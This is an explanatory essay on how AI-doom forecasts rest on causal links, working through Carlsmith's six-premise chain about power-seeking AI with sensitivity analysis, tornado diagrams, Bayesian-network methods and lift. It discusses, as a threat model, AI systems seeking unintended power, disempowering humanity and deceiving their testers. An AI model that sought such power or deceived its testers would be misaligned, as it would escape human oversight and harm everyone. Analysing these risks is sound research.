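# Which causal links an AI forecast depends on, and how to find them

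## How does a forecast about AI come to rest on causal links?

Forecasts about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often end in a single probability that AI will kill a large part of humanity, or permanently take control from humans, by some date. This figure is informally called p(doom). A more neutral term is outcome probability, which means the final number a forecast gives for an AI outcome. The number usually depends on judgments about what leads to what, such as whether developers will build very capable systems, whether those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and whether people will notice in time. Some forecasters write these judgments down and others hold them only as a hunch, but anyone who wants to check or dispute the number has to find out what they are.

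Published estimates of the chance of AI doom vary widely. Scribner (2026) gathered several in September 2026 in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Elon Musk has said about 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any estimate is a wild guess, but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That week, an Anthropic researcher put the chance above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

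Expert panels can give much lower probabilities. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The same announcement introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading language models. Their median was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, with single models between 1.5% and 7.5% for the later date. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no date attached, and got a median of 10%.

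This spread arises partly because people are answering different questions. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Scribner describes Amodei's estimate as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction. Estimates also depend heavily on how much harm an event must do to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The same panel gave 2% to the far larger catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance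 of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe in that study.

Differences in wording can't explain all of the spread in answers, though. Kauk compared the language models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question word for word, and the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Two researchers who answered 1% and 40% disagree about something, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, or how well governments would react.

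### Conditional probabilities and links

To split a forecast into steps, a forecaster needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B happens: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). For example, in the 2026 expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress and under rapid progress. Slow progress meant that AI was at most a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress meant that by 2030 it matched or surpassed the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% given slow progress and 5% given rapid progress.

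Suppose, for simplicity, that slow and rapid are the only possibilities. Then the outcome probability is a weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow)

Ann gives rapid progress a 25% chance and accepts the experts' risk estimates of 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't, so her total is 2%. Ben accepts the same estimates but thinks rapid progress is 75% likely, so his total is 4%. Carla agrees with Ann about the chance of rapid progress and accepts the 1%, but she thinks rapid progress would carry a 13% risk, so her total is also 4%. Ben and Carla have the same total but disagree about both how fast AI will progress and how dangerous rapid progress would be.

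A link is one step in a causal account, with the conditional probability that it holds given the steps before it. It also needs an explanation of how one thing brings about another, because a conditional probability alone doesn't imply a cause. Rain is more likely when people are carrying umbrellas, but umbrellas don't cause rain. In the survey, for example, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both wrote that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about a later step, whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller warning events to prompt protective measures first.

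### Carlsmith's chain of six premises

When every link must hold for the outcome to happen, the links form a chain, and the probability of the whole is their product:

P(L1 and L2 and … and Ln) = P(L1) × P(L2 | L1) × … × P(Ln | L1, …, Ln−1)

Multiplying the links' probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole chain, even when the links are strongly correlated, provided each probability is conditional on all the earlier links holding. The product shrinks quickly as links are added. Six links at 90% each give 53%, and six at 60% give less than 5%.

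Carlsmith set out a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The outcome is an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. The cause is AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they have a reasonably accurate grasp of what gaining power would do for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

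| | Premise, in plain words | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 2070, building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
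| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He supports some of the six figures better than others. The 65% for feasibility comes from a forecast of AI progress that he does not argue for in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He leaves a 20% chance that the premise about incentives is false, because collections of specialised systems might do the useful work without anything that plans and understands its situation. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek unintended power under any circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be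 hard to build one that only has to behave in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the system deceives its testers.

He assigns a higher probability, 65%, to trillion-dollar damage because, by that point in the chain, dangerous systems are tempting to use, and he expects the less responsible actors to use them and put pressure on the rest. He assigns a lower probability, 40%, to the disempowerment of everyone because that is far more extreme than a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

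He also calls the numbers unstable. When he used low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

How to divide an argument into links is partly a choice. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. The third premise covers everything from the first serious misbehaviour to the catastrophe, which the longer version splits into three premises. He points out that adding steps tends to lower the total, because people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and that a short list can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

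In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* repeats that figure, and *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. The 2022 note gave no new figures for the six premises. Going from 40% to 80% on either the difficulty of building safe systems or whether the damage spreads to all of humanity would have doubled the total. Those are very different changes of mind, one about engineering and the other about whether the world can recover from a disaster.

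### Separate routes and causal maps

The 5% is a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind. Developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, although Scribner reports that experts worry about human misuse as well as loss of control.

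Each separate way in which the same outcome can come about is a route. If the routes are independent of each other and have probabilities r1, r2 and so on, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)(1 − r3)…

Each bracket is the chance that one route does not happen, so the product is the chance that none does. With three routes at 20% each, the chance that at least one happens is 48.8%. Adding a link to a chain lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, while an extra route can only raise the total.

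The formula assumes that the routes are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose two routes both depend on the same technical breakthrough, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, each route has an 80% chance, independently of the other. Each route then has a 40% chance overall, and the formula gives a 64% chance that at least one happens. The correct figure is 48%, because half the time there is no breakthrough and neither route can happen. The formula is safe to use only after conditioning on whatever the routes share.

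People disagree about whether AI risk looks more like a chain or a set of routes. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding a catastrophe, when it could have been about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias people toward low estimates. The arithmetic shows how it could. If safety requires three achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of falling short somewhere is again 48.8%. Carlsmith partly anticipates the objection and answers that some things do require many premises to be true. Both calculations are correct, but one applies if disaster requires a run of failures and the other if a single failure is enough.

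A causal map can hold chains and routes together. It is a diagram of events and the links between them, from which a forecaster computes the outcome probability. The usual mathematical form is a Bayesian network, which *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, defines in two parts. One is a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back round in a circle. The other is a table for each variable, with its probability under every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

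P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

A standard example involves rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Rain has a 20% chance and affects whether the sprinkler runs, which it does on 40% of dry days and 1% of rainy ones. The grass is wet with probability 99% after both rain and the sprinkler, 80% after rain alone, 90% after the sprinkler alone and 1% after neither. Together, these cases give a 45% chance of wet grass. The same probabilities can be used to reason from effect to cause, so someone who sees wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 35%.

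Carlsmith's argument is close to the simplest possible network, because only the row of each table where all the earlier premises hold counts toward his total. A map's structure is its choice of events and arrows. Two forecasters can disagree about the structure or about the numbers in the tables.

### Three senses in which a link can matter

A link can matter because changing it changes the outcome probability a lot. This effect depends only on one map and the figures in it, so one person can work it out alone.

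A link can also matter because it explains why people disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, researchers brought together 11 forecasters sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, in April and May 2023, to find out why they disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. A link on which both groups agreed could not explain the gap, however much it affected everyone's overall forecasts.

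A link can also matter because it is worth investigating. This is true only if someone can learn something about it while there is still time to act, and the answer has a fair chance of changing the probability of the outcome.

The most important link can easily differ from one of these senses to another. Suppose two readers accept all of Carlsmith's figures except the one for feasibility, which one reader puts at 65% and the other at 95%. Their totals are 5.1% and 7.5%, and feasibility explains the entire difference. Yet either reader's total would change by more than this if they doubled their figure for whether the damage spreads to all of humanity. That link is hard to investigate, because the most direct evidence would arrive only after AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. The difficulty of building safe systems is probably a better subject for research, since people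 can start testing the systems they have.

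## What happens to the forecast when one link is changed at a time?

To find out how much a link matters, a forecaster can change it, leave the others alone and see how far the outcome probability moves. This is one-at-a-time perturbation, and for a short chain it takes a few minutes with a calculator:

1. Fix a baseline, meaning one figure for every link, and compute the outcome probability.
2. Move one link to a new figure.
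3. Recompute the outcome probability and record the change.
4. Put the link back to its baseline figure.
5. Do the same for each of the other links, then rank the links by the size of the change.

Holding the other links fixed makes sense in a chain because each figure is conditional on the steps before it. Someone who becomes more confident that developers can build APS systems by 2070 doesn't have to change their mind about what would happen once such systems exist.

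The procedure doesn't specify how far to move each link, and the ranking depends heavily on that choice. Carlsmith's chain, whose links of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% multiply to 5.1%, illustrates this.

### How far to move each link

One option is to move every link by the same number of percentage points. In a chain, the outcome probability P is the link's own probability p times the product of all the other links, so the derivative (the change in P per unit of change in p) is P/p. This is 0.128 for each of Carlsmith's two 40% links and 0.054 for the 95% link. P/p is also what P would become if the link were certain, so setting a 40% link to 1 raises P from 5.1% to 12.8%, while setting the 95% link to 1 raises it only to 5.4%. With equal absolute steps, the least probable link in a chain always has the largest effect. The online map of AI threats that Herrington describes in *We made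 a map of the doom debate* has a panel showing this derivative for each value a user sets.

The total is the product of six links, so cutting any one of them by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth, from 5.14% to 4.62%. The ratio of the two percentage changes is the elasticity, which is exactly 1 for every link in a chain. The links have equal effects partly because we changed each link's chance of holding. If we instead cut one link's chance of failing by a tenth, the effect depends on the link. A 40% link rises to 46% and raises the total to 5.9%, but the 95% link rises only to 95.5% and barely changes the total.

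A third option is to take equal steps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Equal steps in log-odds correspond to equally strong evidence. An observation that is twice as likely if a link holds as if it fails doubles the odds, whatever they were before. Doubling the odds takes a link from 40% to 57%, but only from 95% to 97.4%. The derivative of P with respect to the log-odds of p is P/p × p(1 − p) = P(1 − p), so a nearly certain link has almost no effect. The links rank in the same order as with equal absolute steps, because P/p and P(1 − p) both fall as p rises. But doubling the odds of the top link changes P about 17 times as much as doubling the odds of the bottom one, compared with 2.4 times as much for equal absolute steps.

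None of these steps accounts for uncertainty about each link. To include it, a forecaster can give each link a low and a high plausible figure and calculate the swing, which is how much the outcome probability changes when the link moves from one figure to the other. Carlsmith's report doesn't list the low and high figures he tried, but estimates from other forecasters can be used instead. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to assess his six premises. Carlsmith reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their figures were higher than his for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%).

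In the table, each link's range runs from Carlsmith's figure to theirs. The table shows how many percentage points the total changes when one link moves across its range and the other five stay at Carlsmith's figures.

| Link | Carlsmith's figure | Up 5 points | Down by a tenth | Odds doubled | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | +0.40 | −0.51 | +1.09 | 1.2 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | +0.32 | −0.51 | +0.57 | 0.6 |
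| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | +0.64 | −0.51 | +2.20 | 2.3 |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | +0.40 | −0.51 | +1.09 | 3.2 |
| Nearly everyone loses power | 40% | +0.64 | −0.51 | +2.20 | 4.5 |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe | 95% | +0.27 | −0.51 | +0.13 | 3.0 |

The last premise has the smallest effect when every link moves by 5 points or has its odds doubled, but it has the third-largest swing. The superforecasters' figure for it is 55 points below Carlsmith's, and even a small effect per point adds up over that distance. The difficulty of building safe systems drops from joint first in those tests to fourth by swing. Carlsmith regards the last premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, so better forecasting might not shrink its swing.

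The swing is probably the most useful of the four for deciding which link to argue about, because it combines the structure of the map with the uncertainty about each figure. But it is reliable only if the ranges reflect that uncertainty. The gap between one man's estimate and a panel's median doesn't measure how uncertain either side is, and it would be zero for any link on which they agreed, even if both were guessing.

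The derivatives also depend on the baseline. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for each link gives about 0.2%, although their median answer for the whole argument was 1%, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the total. Starting from that 0.2%, the derivative for whether nearly everyone loses power is 0.042, five times that of any other link. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, it only ties with the derivative for the difficulty of building safe systems. Raising the loss-of-power link from the superforecasters' 5% to Carlsmith's 40% multiplies their product by eight, to 1.7%.

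No single change to Carlsmith's figures raises the total above 12.8%, far below the 40% he got with his high-end figures. Changing one link at a time misses the effect of changing several together, so it can rank inputs badly in nonlinear models, as *Sensitivity analysis* (IEEE) explains.

### The tornado diagram

A tornado diagram shows the swings as horizontal bars, one per link, with a vertical line marking the baseline. The bars are sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the diagram its funnel shape. O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph* describes the usual method, which uses a middle, low and high value for each uncertain quantity. There is a 10% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 10% chance that it is above the high one. The analyst sets every quantity to its middle value, changes one at a time to its low and high values, and ranks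 the quantities by the difference between the two results.

These are the bars for Carlsmith's chain, from top to bottom:

| Link | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone loses power (5% to 40%) | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Trillion-dollar damage (25% to 65%) | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe (40% to 95%) | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build (40% to 58%) | 5.1% | 7.4% |
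| APS systems feasible (65% to 80%) | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives (80% to 90%) | 5.1% | 5.8% |

Every bar has one end on the baseline because Carlsmith's figure is one end of each range. In an ordinary tornado diagram, the baseline lies inside each range. The three links on which the superforecasters were more sceptical than Carlsmith all have longer bars than the three on which they were more worried, which is how they could give higher figures for half of the links and still end up with a much lower total.

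The tornado diagram is most useful when people disagree about the inputs. O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important* advises dropping a disagreement if the quantity is low on the diagram and working through it if the quantity is near the top. By that standard, Carlsmith and the superforecasters could safely drop their disagreement about the strength of the incentives, since moving from 80% to 90% changes the forecast by only 0.6 points.

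However, a bar shows the result only at the two ends of a quantity's range. A spiderplot draws a line for each quantity, showing the result at every value in between. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both, since a spiderplot gives more detail about fewer quantities. The bars leave out little in a chain, because the lines are straight, but in a network the lines can bend.

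### Changing an entry in a network

In a causal map with branches, the numbers to move are the entries in the probability tables. As long as nobody has entered any observations, the outcome probability is a linear function of any single entry. Take the rain and sprinkler network, and let r be the chance of rain, with a baseline of 20%. The grass has an 80.19% chance of being wet if it rains and a 36.6% chance if it doesn't, so:

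P(wet) = 0.366 + 0.4359r

Each extra percentage point of rain adds 0.44 points to the chance of wet grass, whether r is 5% or 95%.

Things change once someone sees that the grass is wet and wants to know whether it rained:

P(rain | wet) = 0.8019r / (0.366 + 0.4359r)

Raising r from 10% to 20% now raises the answer from 20% to 35%, but raising r from 80% to 90% raises it only from 90% to 95%. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2000) proves that the probability of any outcome, given some evidence, is (ax + b)/(cx + d), where x is one table entry and a, b, c and d depend on the other entries. Only three of these constants are independent, so a forecaster can work out the whole curve by running the network with a few values of x. In a map of AI risk, the formula applies as soon as the forecaster enters something that has already happened, such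 as an AI system deceiving its testers.

The entries in a row must add up to 100%, so changing one forces a change in the rest. If the variable has only two values, the other entry is whatever remains. If it has more, analysts usually keep the ratios between the remaining entries the same. Chan and Darwiche, in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2002), give the example of a row with 60%, 30% and 10%. Raising the 60% to 80% leaves 20% for the other two, which fall to 15% and 5%.

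This is a convention, and a forecaster may have good reason to break it. Suppose the three entries stand for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage might raise the chance of slow progress by ruling out rapid progress and taking only 10 points from moderate progress. If rapid progress is the most dangerous kind, the outcome probability then falls further than under the usual rescaling.

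Evidence can also change which entries matter. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) studied a network for judging the stage of cancer of the oesophagus, with 42 variables and 932 table entries. With no patient data entered, 206 of the entries influenced the probabilities of the stages. When they entered data from 156 real patients, one patient at a time, the influential entries differed from patient to patient, and in one case there were 826.

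Because the curve bends, the derivative at the baseline can understate how much an error in an entry matters. One entry in the cancer network was the 7% chance that an ultrasound scan shows the cancer has spread to the neck when it hasn't. For one patient, the derivative of the probability of stage III cancer was only 0.53 in size at that point. It would have been 4.74 if the entry had been 2%, and 0.07 if it had been 20%. The curve turns sharply at about 5%, so a small error in the 7% could have mattered a great deal. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore recommend checking every entry whose derivative is larger than 1 in size and every entry whose value is close to the bend.

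Computing is no longer much of an obstacle. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (*The YODO algorithm*, 2023) wrote a program that finds the derivatives for all entries in a single pass, and ran it on networks with up to 100,000 entries.

### Why extreme probabilities need care

Chan and Darwiche began with cases where tiny changes had surprisingly large effects. In one of their networks, a fire or tampering can set off an alarm, people may then leave the building, and someone may report that they are leaving. If there was such a report and no sign of smoke, the probability of tampering was 50%. Raising the prior chance of tampering from 2% to 3.6% was enough to bring this to 65%, and so was lowering the chance of a false report from 1% to 0.47%.

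They then proved a limit on how steep such effects can be. For an entry p in the table of a two-valued variable, and an outcome with probability P given the evidence:

|dP/dp| ≤ P(1 − P) / (p(1 − p))

The limit depends only on the entry's probability p and the outcome's probability P. It grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1 and shrinks as P approaches 0 or 1, so it is highest when the entry is extreme and the outcome isn't. With an entry at 2% and an outcome at 50%, the derivative can be as high as 12.8. In Carlsmith's chain, with an entry at 40% and an outcome at 5.1%, it can be no higher than 0.20, and it is actually 0.128.

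An artificial example illustrates the worst case. Suppose one event has a prior probability of one in a million and another has a prior of 999,999 in a million. We then learn that either both happened or neither did. Each event is now 50% likely, because those two outcomes were equally improbable. If we lower the first prior from one in a million to zero, the probability of each event drops from 50% to zero.

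Measured in log-odds, the effect always has a ceiling. However large the change to the entry, the log-odds of the outcome never move by more than the log-odds of the entry:

|change in log-odds of P| ≤ |change in log-odds of p|

Doubling the odds of an entry can at most double or halve the odds of the outcome. This is useful in an argument because it requires no knowledge of the rest of the map. Suppose a critic thinks a 40% entry behind a 5.1% forecast should be 45%. If the variable has two values, the corrected forecast must lie between 4.2% and 6.2%. In Carlsmith's chain, it would be 5.8%.

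For the same reason, small probabilities deserve more attention than they usually get. Going from 50% to 50.9% multiplies the odds by 1.04, while going from 0.1% to 1%, also a change of 0.9 points, multiplies them by 10. Few people can say why they chose 1% rather than 0.1% for a speculative event, but when that event is a link in a chain, the choice changes the chain's total probability tenfold.

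The data from Good Judgment's project listed one forecaster as answering 0.01% on several questions. Carlsmith read the forecaster's written review and thought it supported vaguer answers, such as "Less than .5%", so he changed the spreadsheet. If a forecaster means 0.4% for one premise and the spreadsheet has 0.01%, the product for that forecaster is 40 times too low.

When an outcome is unlikely, a chart in percentage points can make a large relative change in its probability look small. If changing one link tripled the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for 2030, the chart would show a rise of only 0.6 percentage points. Ratios or log-odds are a better scale for such outcomes.

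### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have a similar problem. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts could combine to cause an accident, and want to know which failures matter most. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define several measures for this. Let P₁ be the probability of the accident if a particular failure is certain to happen, P₀ the probability if it is certain not to happen, and P the probability as things stand. Then:

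- Birnbaum importance = P₁ − P₀
- Risk achievement worth = P₁ / P
- Risk reduction worth = P / P₀

Birnbaum importance is the derivative of the accident's probability with respect to the failure's probability. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They recommended risk reduction worth for choosing improvements that would make a plant safer, and risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need maintenance to keep the risk from rising.

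In Carlsmith's chain, P₀ is zero for every link, because breaking any of them prevents the catastrophe he describes. Birnbaum importance is then P/p, which is 0.128 for the 40% links and 0.054 for the last link. Risk achievement worth is 1/p, which is 2.5 for the 40% links, 1.54 for the 65% links, 1.25 for incentives and 1.05 for the last link. Risk reduction worth is infinite for all six, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

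Changing one link at a time becomes informative once there is another route to the outcome. Suppose the power-seeking scenarios that don't fit Carlsmith's premises form an independent route with a 2% probability, bringing the total to 7.0%.

| | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 40% link | 0.126 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| The 95% link | 0.053 | 1.04 | 3.5 |
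| The extra route | 0.949 | 14.2 | 1.4 |

The extra route has by far the highest Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, because if it were certain, the catastrophe would be certain too. It has the lowest risk reduction worth, because closing it off removes only 2 percentage points. The chain is therefore the better place to start looking for ways to lower the risk. Anyone worried that the forecast has missed something should check more carefully whether the extra route is really as unlikely as 2%.

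Haugen and Rausand note that an event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on the event's own probability, which may be a weakness. They still find the measure useful for planning research. An analyst can start with rough estimates for all the events, compute the measure, and spend most of the time getting better data for the events that score highest.

Reactor safety also gives a reason for caution in using these scores. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described how some plants classed a component as highly significant if its risk achievement worth was above 100 or its Fussell-Vesely score was above 0.1. The Fussell-Vesely score is the probability that, given an accident, a minimal combination of failures including that component has occurred. Other plants used different thresholds, and nobody knew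 how the choice related to the frequency of accidents. Under the Fussell-Vesely rule, all six of Carlsmith's links would count as highly significant, because a chain has only one such combination and it includes every link.

The committee called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". It noted that a group of components can matter even if no single one does, and that leaving fires or human error out of the model distorts the scores. Similarly, adding a 2% route to Carlsmith's chain lowers the risk achievement worth of a 40% link from 2.5 to 2.1.

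### Changing a link, changing an event and deleting a link

"Changing a link" in a branching map can mean three different operations. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) likewise distinguishes, in its overview, between the effect of changing one table entry, the overall effect of a variable, and the relevance of an arrow. Ann's forecast, with a 25% chance of rapid AI progress and risks of 5% and 1%, is simple enough to show the difference.

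Changing the strength of the link changes what rapid progress would lead to, which is where Carla differs from Ann. The derivative of Ann's total with respect to this strength is 0.25, because the strength matters only if progress is rapid, and she gives that a 0.25 chance.

Ben and Ann disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Changing that probability by one point moves Ann's total by only 0.04 points, because the risks with and without rapid progress differ by 0.04. A one-point change in the risk under rapid progress moves her total about six times as much.

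Deleting the link means removing the arrow, so that the risk of catastrophe no longer depends on the speed of progress. Ann then needs one figure to replace the 5% and the 1%. If she uses their weighted average, 2%, her total stays the same. But her map has changed, because she would no longer have reason to worry more if she heard news of rapid progress.

The outcome probability alone can't show how strong an arrow is. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) measures an arrow's strength by how far removing it shifts the joint distribution of all the variables in the map. One of its examples amounts to tossing two fair coins and checking whether they differ. Fixing one coin as heads or tails leaves the chance of a difference at 50%. Changing one coin at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, even though the second coin decides the result once the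 first has landed.

Modellers can simplify a network by deleting arrows. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) labels each arrow in a model of native fish with the effect that deleting it would have on the variable it points to, to help modellers choose which arrows to remove. Carlsmith's six figures are not enough to calculate these effects for his chain. To delete the arrow from the difficulty of building safe systems to trillion-dollar damage, we would need the probability of that damage if safe systems are not much harder to build, which he does not give in the chain.

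It is easiest to change the probabilities of events with no arrows pointing into them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes varying these probabilities to find which most affect risk thresholds, and using the results to set red lines and intermediate limits for AI development.

When an event has causes of its own, setting it and observing it can lead to different forecasts. In the sprinkler network, the grass should be given a 17% chance of being wet if someone switches the sprinkler off, but a 24% chance if someone finds it already off, because an idle sprinkler is a sign of rain. Forecasters need to make the same distinction when they ask how an international treaty on AI would change the risk. Imposing a treaty on the map leaves its causes as they were, but news that governments have signed one may also be a sign that something had already alarmed them.

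## What does lift measure, and when does it mislead?

A forecaster who hears that governments have signed an AI treaty may become more worried or less, and lift puts a number on the change. The lift of an event is the probability of the outcome given the event, divided by the probability of the outcome overall:

lift = P(outcome | event) / P(outcome)

Lift is the factor by which a forecast would change if we learned that an event on the causal map had happened. A lift of 1 means the news would not change the forecast, a lift of 2 means it would double the forecast, and a lift of 0.5 means it would halve it. Measuring lift leaves every figure on the map unchanged, unlike one-at-a-time perturbation, which changes one of them.

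The term "lift" comes from association-rule mining, the search through shop records for products people tend to buy together. Brin, Motwani, Ullman and Tsur introduced the measure under the name "interest", according to *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules*. If 10% of all baskets contain butter but 30% of baskets with bread do, bread has a lift of 3 for butter.

### Lift, likelihood ratios and differences

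Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 5% chance, an event a 20% chance, and the outcome a 15% chance if the event happens. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain the event, and 30 of those end in the outcome. The outcome happens in 50 futures altogether, so the other 20 must be among the 800 without the event, which makes its probability there 2.5%. There are several ways to compare these figures:

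| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 15% / 5% | 3 |
| Risk ratio | 15% / 2.5% | 6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 60% / 17.9% | 3.4 |
| Difference in probabilities | 15% − 2.5% | 12.5 points |

The risk ratio is twice the lift because it compares futures with the event to futures without it, while lift compares them to all futures. People easily confuse the two. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The ratio of 5 is a lift only if the baseline includes the chance that models gain those abilities. If the baseline assumes they don't, 5 is the risk ratio and the lift is smaller.

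The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event in futures where the outcome happens (30 of 50, or 60%) divided by its probability in futures where it doesn't (170 of 950, or 17.9%). It is also the number by which news of the event multiplies the odds of the outcome, here from 5:95 to 15:85. The two measures are related by

likelihood ratio = lift × (1 − P(outcome)) / (1 − P(outcome | event))

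For an unlikely outcome, the last factor is close to 1 and the two measures nearly agree. They diverge when the outcome is likely. News that raises a forecast from 50% to 90% has a lift of only 1.8 but a likelihood ratio of 9. The likelihood ratio is therefore the better measure of how strong evidence is, especially when comparing people whose forecasts start far apart.

Ratios can also make a trivial change look important. Going from 0.001% to 0.01% is a lift of 10, but it adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A shop has the same problem when it wants to know how many extra sales a pairing brings in. It can use leverage, which is the difference between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. In the example, the event and the outcome occur together in 30 futures out of 1,000. If they were independent, that number would be 10, so the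 leverage is 2 percentage points.

### The ceiling on lift

Lift is symmetric. The definition can be rewritten as

lift = P(outcome and event) / (P(outcome) × P(event)) = P(event | outcome) / P(event)

which in the example is 60% / 20%, again 3. In the network with rain and a sprinkler, rain has a lift of 1.77 for wet grass, and wet grass has a lift of 1.77 for rain. Lift therefore says nothing about which of two things causes the other.

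Lift can't exceed 1/P(outcome), because no probability can exceed 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts doom at 99.99%, can't consistently give any event a lift for doom above about 1.0001. By symmetry, lift can't exceed 1/P(event) either. In the worked example, the two limits are 20 and 5, so the highest possible lift is 5. A lift of 5 would mean the outcome never happens without the event.

This is why a lift of 3 may be large for one event and modest for another. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013) recommends judging measures like lift against the range of values they could have taken, and credits McNicholas and colleagues with doing this for lift in 2008. When the lowest possible lift is zero, the simplest version is to divide the lift by its highest possible value, which here gives 3/5, or 0.6.

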